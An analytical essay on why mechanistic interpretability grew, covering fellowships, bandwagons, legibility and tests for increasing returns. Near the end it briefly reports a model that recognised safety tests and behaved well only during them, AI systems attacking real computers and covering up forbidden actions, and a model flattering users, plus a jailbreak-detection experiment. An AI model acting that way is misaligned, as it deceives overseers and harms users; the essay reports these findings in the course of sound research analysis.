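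One way to classify a release is to ask whether it would have happened if interpretability had stayed as small as it was in 2020. Llama and Qwen would almost certainly have been released anyway, and so would PyTorch, the general AI software that NNsight extends. Gemma Scope would have been much less worthwhile with only a few dozen potential users.

Pythia is harder to classify because it is both a set of released weights and a tool made with researchers like these in mind. EleutherAI designed it partly for research on how models develop during training, and published many intermediate versions of each model for that purpose. The safest approach is to do the subtraction twice, counting Pythia first as an outside cause and then as one of the field's own tools.

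## Checking the pull of jobs and fellowships

Open models and free tools let outsiders do interpretability research, but it was fellowships and job prospects that gave newcomers good reasons to choose it over other subjects. People who enter through a fellowship can later supervise others, so the field could have kept growing this way without anyone becoming more productive. However, fellows wrote only a small share of the papers, and most of what draws people to a fellowship applies to all AI safety research.

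### What a newcomer gains

Fellowships offer a quick way into research. MATS, the best known, assigns newcomers to established researchers. It takes people "from zero to conference papers in a few months", according to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team and mentors at MATS. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that pay a stipend or cover costs, and most don't require a doctorate or earlier publications. Charities linked to effective altruism pay for many of the places. Interpretability is also fairly easy to start. Nanda thinks basic linear algebra is enough mathematics for most people, and recommends starting with two-week projects.

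Getting a place is much harder. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's account, puts the MATS acceptance rate at 5 to 8 per cent, based partly on hearsay. The applicant spent 22 hours on the application, including 13 on questions from particular mentors, and wasn't accepted.

MATS has so many applicants that the number of places limits how many people can enter the field through it. If interpretability became twice as popular and MATS offered no more places, the programme would turn more people away, though some of them might still join the field through a doctorate or by working on their own. Adding places would require more mentors and more money.

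### Training for ordinary engineering jobs

A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* suggested that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning engineering better than other kinds of alignment research do, and was confident that a fair number of young researchers choose it partly for this reason. AI companies would also have a reason to sponsor places for junior researchers, because they know how to judge the work and because some of the people they hire may later help build more capable models.

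Another commenter found it plausible that newcomers think this way but doubted that Google DeepMind supports Nanda's MATS group in order to recruit engineers. A further objection was that people who already like engineering might choose interpretability because it suits them. In that case, the subject would attract engineers even if it taught them nothing that employers value.

Interpretability probably prepares people for engineering jobs better than theoretical safety work does. Its advantage over other experimental safety research is less clear, because someone who trains models to resist attacks also gets plenty of engineering practice. Nanda points out that the software for training leading models is complex and that thousands of engineers may have worked on it. Short experiments on a small model only partly prepare someone to work on such software.

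If many fellows were using safety research as a route to engineering jobs, many should have ended up in those jobs. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 80 per cent were still working in AI safety, and about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Even if all 30 had come from MATS, they would be only 14 per cent of the 218 MATS fellows in the data.

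These figures make it unlikely that many fellows went on to ordinary engineering jobs at the leading companies, but the figures are rough. Clay used AI tools and quick personal judgements to decide who still worked in safety. The data cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field may be less likely to do. They also include policy and journalism fellows and don't separate interpretability from other subjects. Engineering skills could also attract people who never leave the field, since a graduate may take a risk on safety research knowing they could get an ordinary job if it went badly.

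### How many places were in interpretability

Fellowships would better explain interpretability's growth if they favoured it over other safety subjects. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* classifies the projects offered by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme, and describes such projects as "more like a bet than a menu". A list of projects shows which subjects mentors are willing to spend time on, regardless of what applicants prefer.

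SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors, offered 137 projects in spring 2026. Of the first 53 on its list, six (11 per cent) are tagged "mechanistic interpretability". Another 23 are tagged as governance, policy, strategy, economics or biosecurity, and without those, interpretability's share is 20 per cent. Silva classed 32.5 per cent of the safety papers at ten conferences in 2025 as interpretability, so SPAR doesn't seem to have favoured the subject.

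This comparison has weaknesses too. It rests on only six projects, and the tags miss some relevant work. For example, one project tagged only "alignment" would have newcomers use a model's activations to search for strange behaviour. The list also dates from 2026, when most of the growth had already happened. Someone who published in 2025 more likely started in 2023 or 2024, when mentors' preferences may have been different.

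The number of fellows also limits how much of the growth they could have produced directly. Nanda said in 2025 that he took on about eight people every six months. If all 16 people in a year had each posted a separate preprint, they would have accounted for about 2 per cent of the 657 interpretability preprints in 2025. Even if all 218 MATS fellows in Clay's data had done the same, the share would have been a third. The true share must be much lower, because many MATS fellows work on other subjects and those who work on interpretability often write papers together.

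Yearly figures for applicants and places in each subject would be a better test. If interpretability applications rose between 2022 and 2024 but places didn't, the subject's popularity can't have added many researchers through these programmes. If places rose before the number of papers did, fellowships could have contributed more to the growth. Comparing these figures with those for other safety subjects would show whether any rise was specific to interpretability.

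### Why Nanda thinks the subject is too popular

Nanda has probably done as much as anyone to bring people into interpretability, yet he thinks too many people choose it over other safety research. In the interview with Wiblin, he gave several reasons for its popularity. It is "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that technical people find hard to resist. It has better teaching materials than newer subjects such as AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It also needs less computing power than most machine learning research.

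The appeal of the puzzle doesn't on its own explain why growth in preprints nearly stopped in 2022 and then sped up. People in 2020 could already find neural networks fascinating, and they could study small ones cheaply. These attractions could still have made interpretability grow faster than other subjects once the language model boom brought more people into AI.

Teaching materials did change over time, and interpretability researchers wrote many of them. A good tutorial brings in newcomers who would have gone elsewhere, which is feedback, but it can also save each newcomer weeks of confusion. In that respect tutorials are like the field's shared tools. A rise in the number of people who complete a tutorial wouldn't separate the two effects.

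Nanda wants more people to work on mechanistic interpretability, even though it is already popular. He thinks AI safety as a whole is far too small for its importance, so interpretability can have more than its share of safety researchers and still have too few. He also argues that people aren't interchangeable. He expects he would be much less effective in another field, because he enjoys these problems and is motivated by quick results. He advises anyone indifferent between subjects to choose a more neglected one.

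By December 2026 there was another reason to want more interpretability researchers. Lindsey describes growing concern at Anthropic that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the trend continues, safety teams will need more people who can look inside a model. This demand would come from changes in the models, so it would be an outside cause of any further growth.

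### How a bandwagon keeps growing

A bandwagon is a field that attracts people because others have already joined. In fellowships this can happen through mentoring. Someone learns the subject as a fellow, publishes a few papers and then takes on fellows of their own. Suppose that each mentor trains f fellows a year and that a share q of them become mentors the next year. If no mentor quits, the number of mentors grows each year by a factor of

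g = 1 + f · q

If every mentor took 16 fellows a year, as Nanda does, only one fellow in 20 would have to become a mentor for the number of mentors to grow 1.8-fold a year, the average growth rate of interpretability preprints from 2020 to 2025. Few mentors take that many. With four fellows each, one in five would have to become a mentor, and more than that to replace mentors who quit. None of this growth requires β to be above 1.

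AI safety shows signs of such a chain. Clay found that 15 per cent of MATS fellows had done another fellowship first, and counted 13 fellows with a direct link between MATS and SPAR. *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* places SPAR one stage below MATS, so many of these people were probably moving up. People with links to MATS also supervise newcomers elsewhere. Three of the first 53 SPAR projects have a mentor who lists MATS as an affiliation.

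However, none of those three projects is tagged as interpretability. A researcher at Goodfire was also offering a project on how to test models that realise they are being tested. Mentors who learned interpretability can steer newcomers into other subjects, so the chain of mentoring may have expanded AI safety in general more than interpretability.

The sociologist Joan Fujimura described a much larger bandwagon in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988). She defined a bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. In the early 1980s, many cancer researchers turned to oncogenes, genes that can help make a normal cell cancerous.

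Fujimura attributes the bandwagon to what she calls a package, a theory combined with a standard set of techniques. The theory offered a common explanation for many kinds of cancer, so researchers with different interests could connect their work to it. Molecular biologists had made the techniques, which cut, copied and recombined DNA, routine enough for other laboratories to adopt. Researchers could then design projects they had a good chance of finishing. As more laboratories and funders committed themselves, others had more reason to join.

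Interpretability had a similar package:

| | Cancer research | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared theory | Oncogenes help cause many cancers | Networks contain features and circuits |
| Standard techniques | Recombinant DNA methods | Activation patching, sparse autoencoders |
| People who could switch | Cancer researchers in other specialties | Language and vision researchers |
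| What they could keep using | Knowledge of tumours or viruses | Knowledge of language or images |

The comparison with cancer research makes a bandwagon in interpretability more plausible, because it shows that established researchers may adopt a new approach without abandoning what they know. It also fits what happened when language researchers began to call their existing work mechanistic. But cancer research already had many laboratories that could switch, whereas interpretability started with a handful of people, so more of its growth had to come from people new to the subject.

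Fujimura's account also shows why a bandwagon and higher productivity can be hard to separate. Standard DNA techniques made experiments easier, so people could have joined both because the approach was popular and because it let them get more done. Molecular biologists had developed the basic techniques outside cancer research, which makes them an outside cause. If growing numbers of cancer researchers then improved the techniques for one another, those improvements would be a source of increasing returns. Fujimura explains why people committed themselves to the approach, but we can't infer from that how much each laboratory's output changed.

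### Telling a bandwagon from increasing returns

Researchers can distinguish a bandwagon from increasing returns by measuring output per person. Other things equal, only increasing returns should make people with the same experience produce more in a larger field.

Average output can be misleading because a fast-growing field has many beginners. Suppose that experienced researchers write one paper a year and newcomers write half a paper:

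| | Small field | Large field, same productivity | Large field, everyone 20% more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researchers | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| Newcomers | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Papers a year | 90 | 350 | 420 |
| Papers per person | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

In the last column, everyone is 20 per cent more productive because the field is larger, yet papers per person have fallen. Calculating β from the totals would give about 0.96, wrongly suggesting slightly diminishing returns. Comparing newcomers with newcomers, and experienced researchers with experienced researchers, avoids this mistake.

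Nanda's successive groups of fellows come close to such a comparison, since they are similar in size and belong to the same programme. He told Wiblin that his latest group was notably more productive than earlier ones. But he thought language models had probably sped up their work, which would raise A rather than β. Nanda may also have become a better mentor. And if more people apply for the same eight places, he can choose stronger applicants, so popularity could raise the group's output without making any individual more productive.

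A better test would follow newcomers in several machine learning subjects and compare their output in, say, their second year. Language models should help people in all of these subjects. If second-year output rose more in interpretability than in the other subjects as interpretability grew, and the newcomers had started with similar skills, increasing returns would be a more likely explanation.

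Nanda's estimate of a couple of hundred people in the field in July 2025 can't be used to measure output per person. Dividing that year's 657 preprints by 200 gives more than three per person, so many of the authors must have been people he didn't count.

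## Checking how easy the work is to judge and publish

Newcomers who want a research career need papers that reviewers will accept. They may have chosen interpretability partly for its legibility, meaning how easily outsiders such as reviewers and funders can tell what a project is and whether it succeeded. Interpretability papers suit conferences well, but most of the features that make them easy to judge already existed in 2020, when the field was tiny, and some of the others came from the field's own growth.

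### Four things that make a paper easy to judge

Legibility has at least four parts that someone can check in a given paper:

- The question is small enough for one paper to answer.
- A reviewer can test the result, or at least see how to test it.
- An outsider can grasp the work from a picture or an example.
- The goal makes sense to people who haven't accepted any argument about the dangers of advanced AI.

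The study of how GPT-2 Small works out whether Mary or John receives a drink is one of the field's best-known papers. On a scale from 0 to 2, it might score as follows:

| Part | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small question | 2 | It covers one small model, one kind of sentence and one predicted word. |
| Testable result | 1 | Anyone can download the model and check that the 26 attention heads matter, but it is harder to check that the explanation is complete. |
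| Clear to an outsider | 1 | The example sentence is easy to follow, but the diagram of the circuit isn't. |
| No argument about AI risk needed | 2 | A linguist could find the question interesting without worrying about AI at all. |

The total is 6 out of 8, though a famous paper is probably easier to judge than an average one. Charbel-Raphaël (2023) estimates in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that explaining the full circuit and the method would take a three-hour video. The study kept its question small by explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it considers those two names.

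The high score on the last part also has a drawback, because a paper that makes sense without any concern about AI risk may do little to reduce that risk. Charbel-Raphaël sees no clear way for this finding to help detect deception by an AI system, which many people give as a main reason for doing interpretability research.

Some interpretability work is much easier for outsiders to grasp. Amodei describes Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so even people without technical training could see that something inside it had changed.

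Mechanistic interpretability probably benefited in its early years from not needing an argument about AI risk. The organisers of the *neurips ml safety workshop 2022* believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risks explicitly. They offered $50,000 in prizes to authors who explained how their work related to those risks, presumably because few would otherwise have done so.

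### Which safety topics reach the conferences

The 2026 classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers gives each of its 2,328 safety papers a single topic. These are some of the totals for 2019 to 2026:

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as their developers intend) | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to cause mistakes) | 298 | 13% |
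| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of how agents reason and choose) | 27 | 1% |
| AI control | 9 | 0.4% |

Interpretability clearly fits these conferences better than agent foundations does. But ease of testing can't be the whole reason, because a reviewer can check a mathematical proof line by line, and no one can check a circuit that thoroughly. Control experiments also produce clear numbers, such as how often a monitor catches a model that is trying to do harm. Agent foundations and control matter mainly to people who already worry about advanced AI, so the fourth part of legibility may be more important than the second. Control is also very new, and the classification may list some control papers among its 53 monitoring papers.

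The legibility explanation fits adversarial robustness less well. Researchers can easily measure how often an attack succeeds, and they can justify the work without arguing about AI risk. Robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, yet interpretability overtook it in 2023. Interpretability probably didn't become easier to judge than robustness that year, so something else probably changed, such as the arrival of ChatGPT.

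The totals also don't show whether reviewers accepted 657 interpretability papers because the work was easy to judge or because it was good. Where researchers choose to submit affects the totals too. According to *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a substantial part of research on making AI do what people intend appears on the Alignment Forum, a curated community website. A theorist who gets useful comments there has little reason to submit to ICML.

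The number of accepted papers is the number of submissions multiplied by the acceptance rate. Interpretability has 24 times as many accepted papers as agent foundations, and the overall acceptance rate at these conferences has stayed between 20 and 30 per cent. If reviewers accepted 40 per cent of interpretability submissions and 10 per cent of agent foundations submissions, acceptance rates would account for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of six would come from the number of submissions.

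ICLR's records would allow a better test, because the conference publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews. Each reviewer scores the paper and states how confident they are. If interpretability papers are easier to judge, their reviewers should be more confident and agree more often than reviewers of other safety papers with similar average scores. Comparing papers with similar scores would help separate how easy a paper is to judge from how good it is, and repeating the comparison for each year would show whether interpretability papers became easier to judge.

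### Tractable problems or merely convenient ones

One commenter on the 2024 forum post *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argued that interpretability is popular because people can make progress on it. They can choose a well-defined project and soon find out whether an idea works. The commenter thought that most research directions that could help align very advanced AI offer neither well-defined projects nor quick feedback, which makes them miserable to work on.

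The same commenter often makes a less flattering argument, that the field resembles someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Both arguments explain people's choice of interpretability in the same way, but they differ on whether success on these well-defined projects brings anyone closer to safe AI.

A post by Charbel-Raphaël gives some evidence that interpretability strongly attracted newcomers in 2023. That June, 14 of the 16 research projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. In a later review of the post, Charbel-Raphaël added that even rough introductions to interpretability engaged students more than carefully prepared sessions on AI risks and solutions.

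The students' reaction supports the idea that interpretability appeals to people who haven't accepted an argument about risk. The project and hackathon figures don't show why people chose the subject. They may also have chosen it because the teaching materials were good or because they enjoy puzzles.

Charbel-Raphaël's main criticism was that other methods would usually achieve the same goals better. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the streetlight charge more briefly, for example when it says that researchers studied induction heads because these were easy to study.

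In a reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody can foresee most uses of a major scientific breakthrough, just as nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. He thought researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality. But he agreed that people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability, given the figures for junior researchers.

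Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended the research as a way to create tools that future safety methods could use. But Shah had become less excited about tracing circuits by hand for simple algorithmic tasks, because these projects kept reusing the same well-tested techniques. Shah preferred practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because researchers who misunderstand the model will fail at them.

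Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, was harsher about the existing tests. When researchers measure how much of a model's performance their explanation accounts for, it typically accounts for less than a far smaller model achieves, even in the most favourable cases they can choose. This is why the GPT-2 study scores only 1 for testability. A reviewer can easily confirm that a component matters, but a complete explanation has to pass a much stricter test.

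In a later review, Charbel-Raphaël was more optimistic about the field, partly because sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, but still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy models.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published a broader critique in AI Frontiers in May 2025, listing results that had looked convincing but failed later tests. Saliency maps seemed to highlight sensible parts of a picture, but they barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. One neuron in BERT appeared to respond to a clear pattern in sentences, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind's researchers spent months finding the components in Chinchilla involved in one task, and these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

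These cases suggest that an attractive picture or example can win people over before anyone has tested it properly. But saliency maps are a weak example against mechanistic interpretability, because Olah coined the term partly to distance his work from them. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the field's popularity to researchers' taste for neat explanations and to enthusiasm among Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, not to easy measurement.

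Three months later, Potts (2025), a Stanford linguist, answered similar objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts pointed out that interpretability had already helped people improve models. The discovery of induction heads, for instance, led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer. But Potts reported no comparable success for safety. When GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, began flattering users excessively, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it, as far as the public knows, without tracing a circuit.

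Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepted part of the criticism in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, conceding that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress. It proposes checking each project against a practical task, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a method can be useful for such tasks without explaining how the model works, so researchers need to be honest about which of the two they are measuring.

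If the critics are right, legibility could have raised the number of researchers and papers without adding much understanding.

### How growth could have made the field easier to judge

Interpretability wasn't always easy to publish. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* reported that many experienced academics thought the field's aims were too ambitious. The commenter thought this might put them off, since universities reward steady publication. The commenter hoped that more published work would change their minds. Much of the early research appeared only on blogs and forums, where it didn't have to satisfy conference reviewers.

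Some people in the field wanted to make its work easier to judge. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues that formal publication gives researchers more legitimacy with grantmakers and lets people outside AI safety discover the field. It also argues that authors who expect to publish take more care to explain their findings and make sure they are robust.

Most of the features that make this work easy to judge and publish were present from the start. The Circuits articles of 2020 addressed small questions about single detectors, used many pictures, and could interest people who had never thought about AI risk. A constant advantage can't explain faster growth on its own. If it doubles the number of papers in both 2023 and 2025, the growth rate between those years is the same as it would have been without it.

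Researchers came to share standard techniques for testing their claims, such as activation patching, and in 2025 MIB gave them a common benchmark. Conferences recruit many reviewers from people who have published there, so a larger field has more reviewers who understand its methods. This is feedback, since growth makes publication easier, which attracts more people.

It could also make returns look as if they were increasing. Suppose the number of researchers grows 5.5-fold and each does the same amount of work as before, but the acceptance rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Published papers then grow 8.25-fold, and the formula gives

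β = ln 8.25 / ln 5.5 ≈ 1.24

even though nobody has become more productive.

Preprints offer a rough check on the size of this effect, because they don't need a conference reviewer's approval. Between 2023 and 2025, labelled conference papers grew about 1.5 times as much as preprints. If easier acceptance explained the whole difference, it would have raised the conference count by about half. But the 95 per cent range for this ratio is about 0.8 to 2.7, so there may have been no effect. The move out of the forums and the different search terms could also explain some of the difference.

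Other safety research was also becoming easier to publish. *You should go to ML conferences*, a forum post written after the 2022 workshop announcement, describes parts of AI safety as completely mainstream and counts about a third of ICML's best paper awards as relevant to safety. As conferences became more open to arguments about AI risk, interpretability would have lost some of its advantage over other safety topics. This fits Silva's finding that interpretability's share of safety papers fell between 2020 and 2025.

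### When wider recognition came

In his April 2025 essay calling for more interpretability research, Amodei described the subject as a natural fit for academics and independent researchers, because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need huge computing resources. The Dallas example also gave readers without technical training an idea of what the researchers were finding.

But in a footnote to the essay, Amodei discusses cultural resistance in universities. He was concerned by reports that ICML had rejected a very popular mechanistic interpretability workshop on "seemingly pretextual grounds". Four months later, Potts was still used to responses ranging from skepticism to dismissal, and he wanted to recruit more of his colleagues. So the field was growing fast while some established academics remained unconvinced.

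The essay came too late to cause most of the measured growth. The number of preprints had already doubled in 2024, and researchers had submitted most of the 2025 conference papers by May, only weeks after the essay appeared. The essay could have encouraged some of the preprints from the second half of 2025. MIT Technology Review (2026) named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies on 12 January 2026, after the preprint and conference counts end.

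Recognition from ICML's 2024 workshop is more likely to have helped cause the growth, since the workshop came before the large rise in 2025. But a workshop needs enough researchers to submit papers and attend, so it was also a result of earlier growth.

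## Testing for increasing returns directly

People who respond to the same event can look as if they are influencing one another. If a hundred researchers take up interpretability in the same year, they may have drawn each other in, or they may all have tried ChatGPT and had the same idea separately. Similarly, researchers in a growing field may get more done because they help one another, or because they all have better models and cheaper computers. A direct test for increasing returns has to distinguish mutual influence from shared causes, and some tests do this much better than others.

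### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). A researcher sees how the members of a group behave and wants to know whether the group's average behaviour influences each member. Manski compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell which one was moving the other.

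*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) contrasts two explanations for why people in a group behave alike. One is an endogenous effect, in which a person becomes more likely to do something because others in the group do it. The other is a correlated effect, in which people behave alike because they are similar or face the same circumstances.

Suppose a university has 50 language researchers, and 20 of them (40 per cent) take up interpretability after ChatGPT's release. Perhaps ChatGPT persuaded all 20 directly and their colleagues made no difference. Or perhaps ChatGPT alone would have persuaded only 20 per cent, but each researcher's chance of switching also rises by half the share of colleagues who switch. If s is the share who end up switching, then

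s = 0.20 + 0.5 · s

which gives s = 0.40, the same 20 people. A second university doesn't necessarily help. If ChatGPT's direct effect there was half as large, both explanations predict that 20 per cent will switch.

The difference matters to a funder. If a grant directly persuades five more people at the first university, the total rises by five under the first explanation and by ten under the second.

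In the formula Y = A · R^β, the conditions for research (A) and the size of the field (R) rose together, so their effects can't be separated. More years of the same pattern wouldn't help. Researchers would need cases where A and R changed at different times or in different places.

Economists face a similar problem when they ask why industries cluster. Wineries may gather in one valley because the climate suits grapes, or because each winery benefits from nearby suppliers and skilled workers. Glenn Ellison and Edward Glaeser showed in 1997 that either kind of cause can produce the same degree of clustering. In *The Geographic Concentration of Industry* (1999), they measured some of the natural advantages of American states, such as cheap electricity and access to the coast. These explained about a fifth of the clustering in manufacturing.

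The other four-fifths also includes every natural advantage that Ellison and Glaeser didn't measure, so it isn't an estimate of how much firms help one another. Likewise, the growth in interpretability that remains after subtracting the language model boom can't be assumed to be due to increasing returns, because it includes the effects of any other outside causes that weren't measured.

### Fitting papers against authors

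The simplest direct test, and the weakest, is to compare a field's papers with its authors over time. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

ln Y = ln A + β · ln R

If A stays constant, the slope of the line is β.

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, tested for increasing returns in several young fields, using databases of papers, authors and publication dates. They also fitted models of how diseases spread, treating a new subject as something researchers catch from one another after a period of apprenticeship. This separates recruitment, which the disease models describe, from output, which the slope β describes. They found that the slopes indicated increasing returns in some fields and decreasing returns in others. So a growing field doesn't necessarily have increasing returns, and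 we can't assume that mechanistic interpretability has the same β as science in general.

Their slopes relate new publications to new authors, which can make a young field's returns look higher than they are. Suppose every researcher writes exactly one paper a year, nobody leaves, and the number of newcomers doubles each year:

| Year | New authors | All active authors | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
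| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 150 | 150 |

New authors grow 8-fold and papers 15-fold, so the slope between the first and last years is ln 15 / ln 8, or about 1.3. The slope is above 1 even though nobody has become more productive, because the count of new authors leaves out earlier recruits who are still writing. Counting all active authors gives the correct slope of 1.

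A model of how disease spreads can also fit the growth of a field whose researchers don't influence one another. If news of ChatGPT reaches people gradually and they need different amounts of time to change research topics, the number of researchers in the field can follow much the same curve as an epidemic.

### Why more collaboration isn't the same as more output

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, extended this line of work to nine fields. They counted two authors as linked if the two had written a paper together, and found that the number of links grew faster than the number of authors in every field.

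| Field | Papers | Authors | Papers per author | Exponent for links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapie and prions | 11,074 | 14,620 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.2 | 1.22 |
| String theory | 9,766 | 25,022 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Sustainability science | 20,455 | 36,984 | 0.6 | 1.27 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,443 | 2,292 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.5 | 1.38 |
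| H5N1 influenza | 86,885 | 66,629 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| Nanotechnology | 521,075 | 333,990 | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 13,500 | 4,190 | 3.2 | 1.17 |

With an exponent of 1.36, a tenfold increase in authors brings about 23 times as many links, so the average author has 2.3 times as many co-authors. These exponents measure how connected the authors are. They are not estimates of β, although they are written the same way and all exceed 1, because a field can become more connected while producing less.

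Suppose 300 people work in separate teams and each appear on one paper a year. In teams of three, they write 100 papers with three links each, or 300 links in total. In teams of five, they write 60 papers with ten links each, or 600 in total. The number of links doubles even though the number of papers falls by 40 per cent.

β depends on how output changes as one field grows, so it can't be estimated from the papers-per-author column either. The totals in that column cover different periods, and fields differ in team size and publishing habits. String theory, for example, has about a quarter as many papers per author as cosmological inflation, although both are branches of theoretical physics.

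The collaboration studies suggest when returns might change. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) had already found that developing fields go from small, separate groups to one large network that links most of their authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser think this happens once people share enough questions, concepts and methods to work together. In seven of the nine fields they studied, it happened before the field had 1,000 authors.

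Mechanistic interpretability may have gone through this change during its recent growth. If so, a rise in papers per author after the change would be some evidence for increasing returns. But interpretability researchers also share methods through forum posts and free software, so a technique could have spread between groups long before they wrote any papers together.

### What the same fit would need for interpretability

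*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 34 preprints in 2020 and 657 in 2025. The test also requires the number of different people who wrote them each year. For every 100 authors in 2020, a β of 1 would imply about 1,930 in 2025, a β of 1.2 about 1,180, and a β of 0.8 about 4,050.

These numbers are far enough apart that an imperfect count of authors would do. If a typical year's papers were 15 per cent above or below the fitted line, and author numbers varied about as much as paper numbers, six years of data would give β to within about 0.18, just enough to tell 1.2 from 1. If the papers were typically 30 per cent above or below the line, the margin would be about 0.35, which is too wide to distinguish the two.

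The estimate of β also depends on how researchers are counted. A language researcher who writes one interpretability paper out of ten shouldn't count the same as someone who works only on interpretability. If part-time authors became more common as the field grew, counting each as a full researcher would make the estimate too low. Weighting each author by the fraction of their papers that are on interpretability would reduce this error. The fit should also allow for the delay between joining the field and publishing.

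Even a precise slope wouldn't solve the reflection problem, because A almost certainly rose between 2020 and 2025. A researcher could allow for this by fitting the same line to other language model topics whose researchers had access to the same models and computers. If the slope is 1.3 for interpretability and 1.2 for comparable topics, better conditions probably explain most of interpretability's excess over 1. The comparison is imperfect because the other topics may have increasing returns too.

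The number of papers is also a poor measure of output. For example, researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs a model's activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A series of papers could therefore report better and better reconstructions without finding many more of the features researchers are looking for.

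A fixed practical task would be a better measure. Researchers could hide the same goal in several copies of a model and compare how long teams with 2023 tools and teams with 2025 tools take to find it. This would show how much the tools had improved, but not whether the field's size was responsible.

### What happens when a laboratory changes direction

Seeing what happens after an outside cause is removed can be more informative than watching the field and its possible causes grow together. If company laboratories were driving the field, their departure should slow its growth or move other researchers to new subjects, whereas self-sustaining growth should continue. The two best-known laboratories in the field both changed direction in 2025 and 2026, which comes close to such a test but falls short in several ways.

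Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported an experiment on whether these help with a practical task, detecting users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals, but the jailbreaks in the test set were not used in training.

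The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the new prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful parts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They compared this detector with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | Nearly perfect, including on the new prompts |
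| One part from the sparse autoencoder | Couldn't even fit the training prompts |
| About 20 parts from the sparse autoencoder | Good on prompts like those in training, clearly worse on the new ones |

Further training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the new prompts when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had thrown away useful information. The autoencoder did help the team find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as punctuation. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

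In December 2025 the same team changed its approach more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a practical problem and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than a simpler method.

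Anthropic's own change became public on 3 December 2026. Lindsey attributes it partly to incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability can help investigators find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The announcement is too recent for anyone to judge its effect on other researchers.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

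The yearly paper counts end in 2025, so they can't yet show how DeepMind's change of direction that December affected the field. The papers at ICLR 2026 wouldn't show it either, because researchers submitted them in autumn 2025, before the change.

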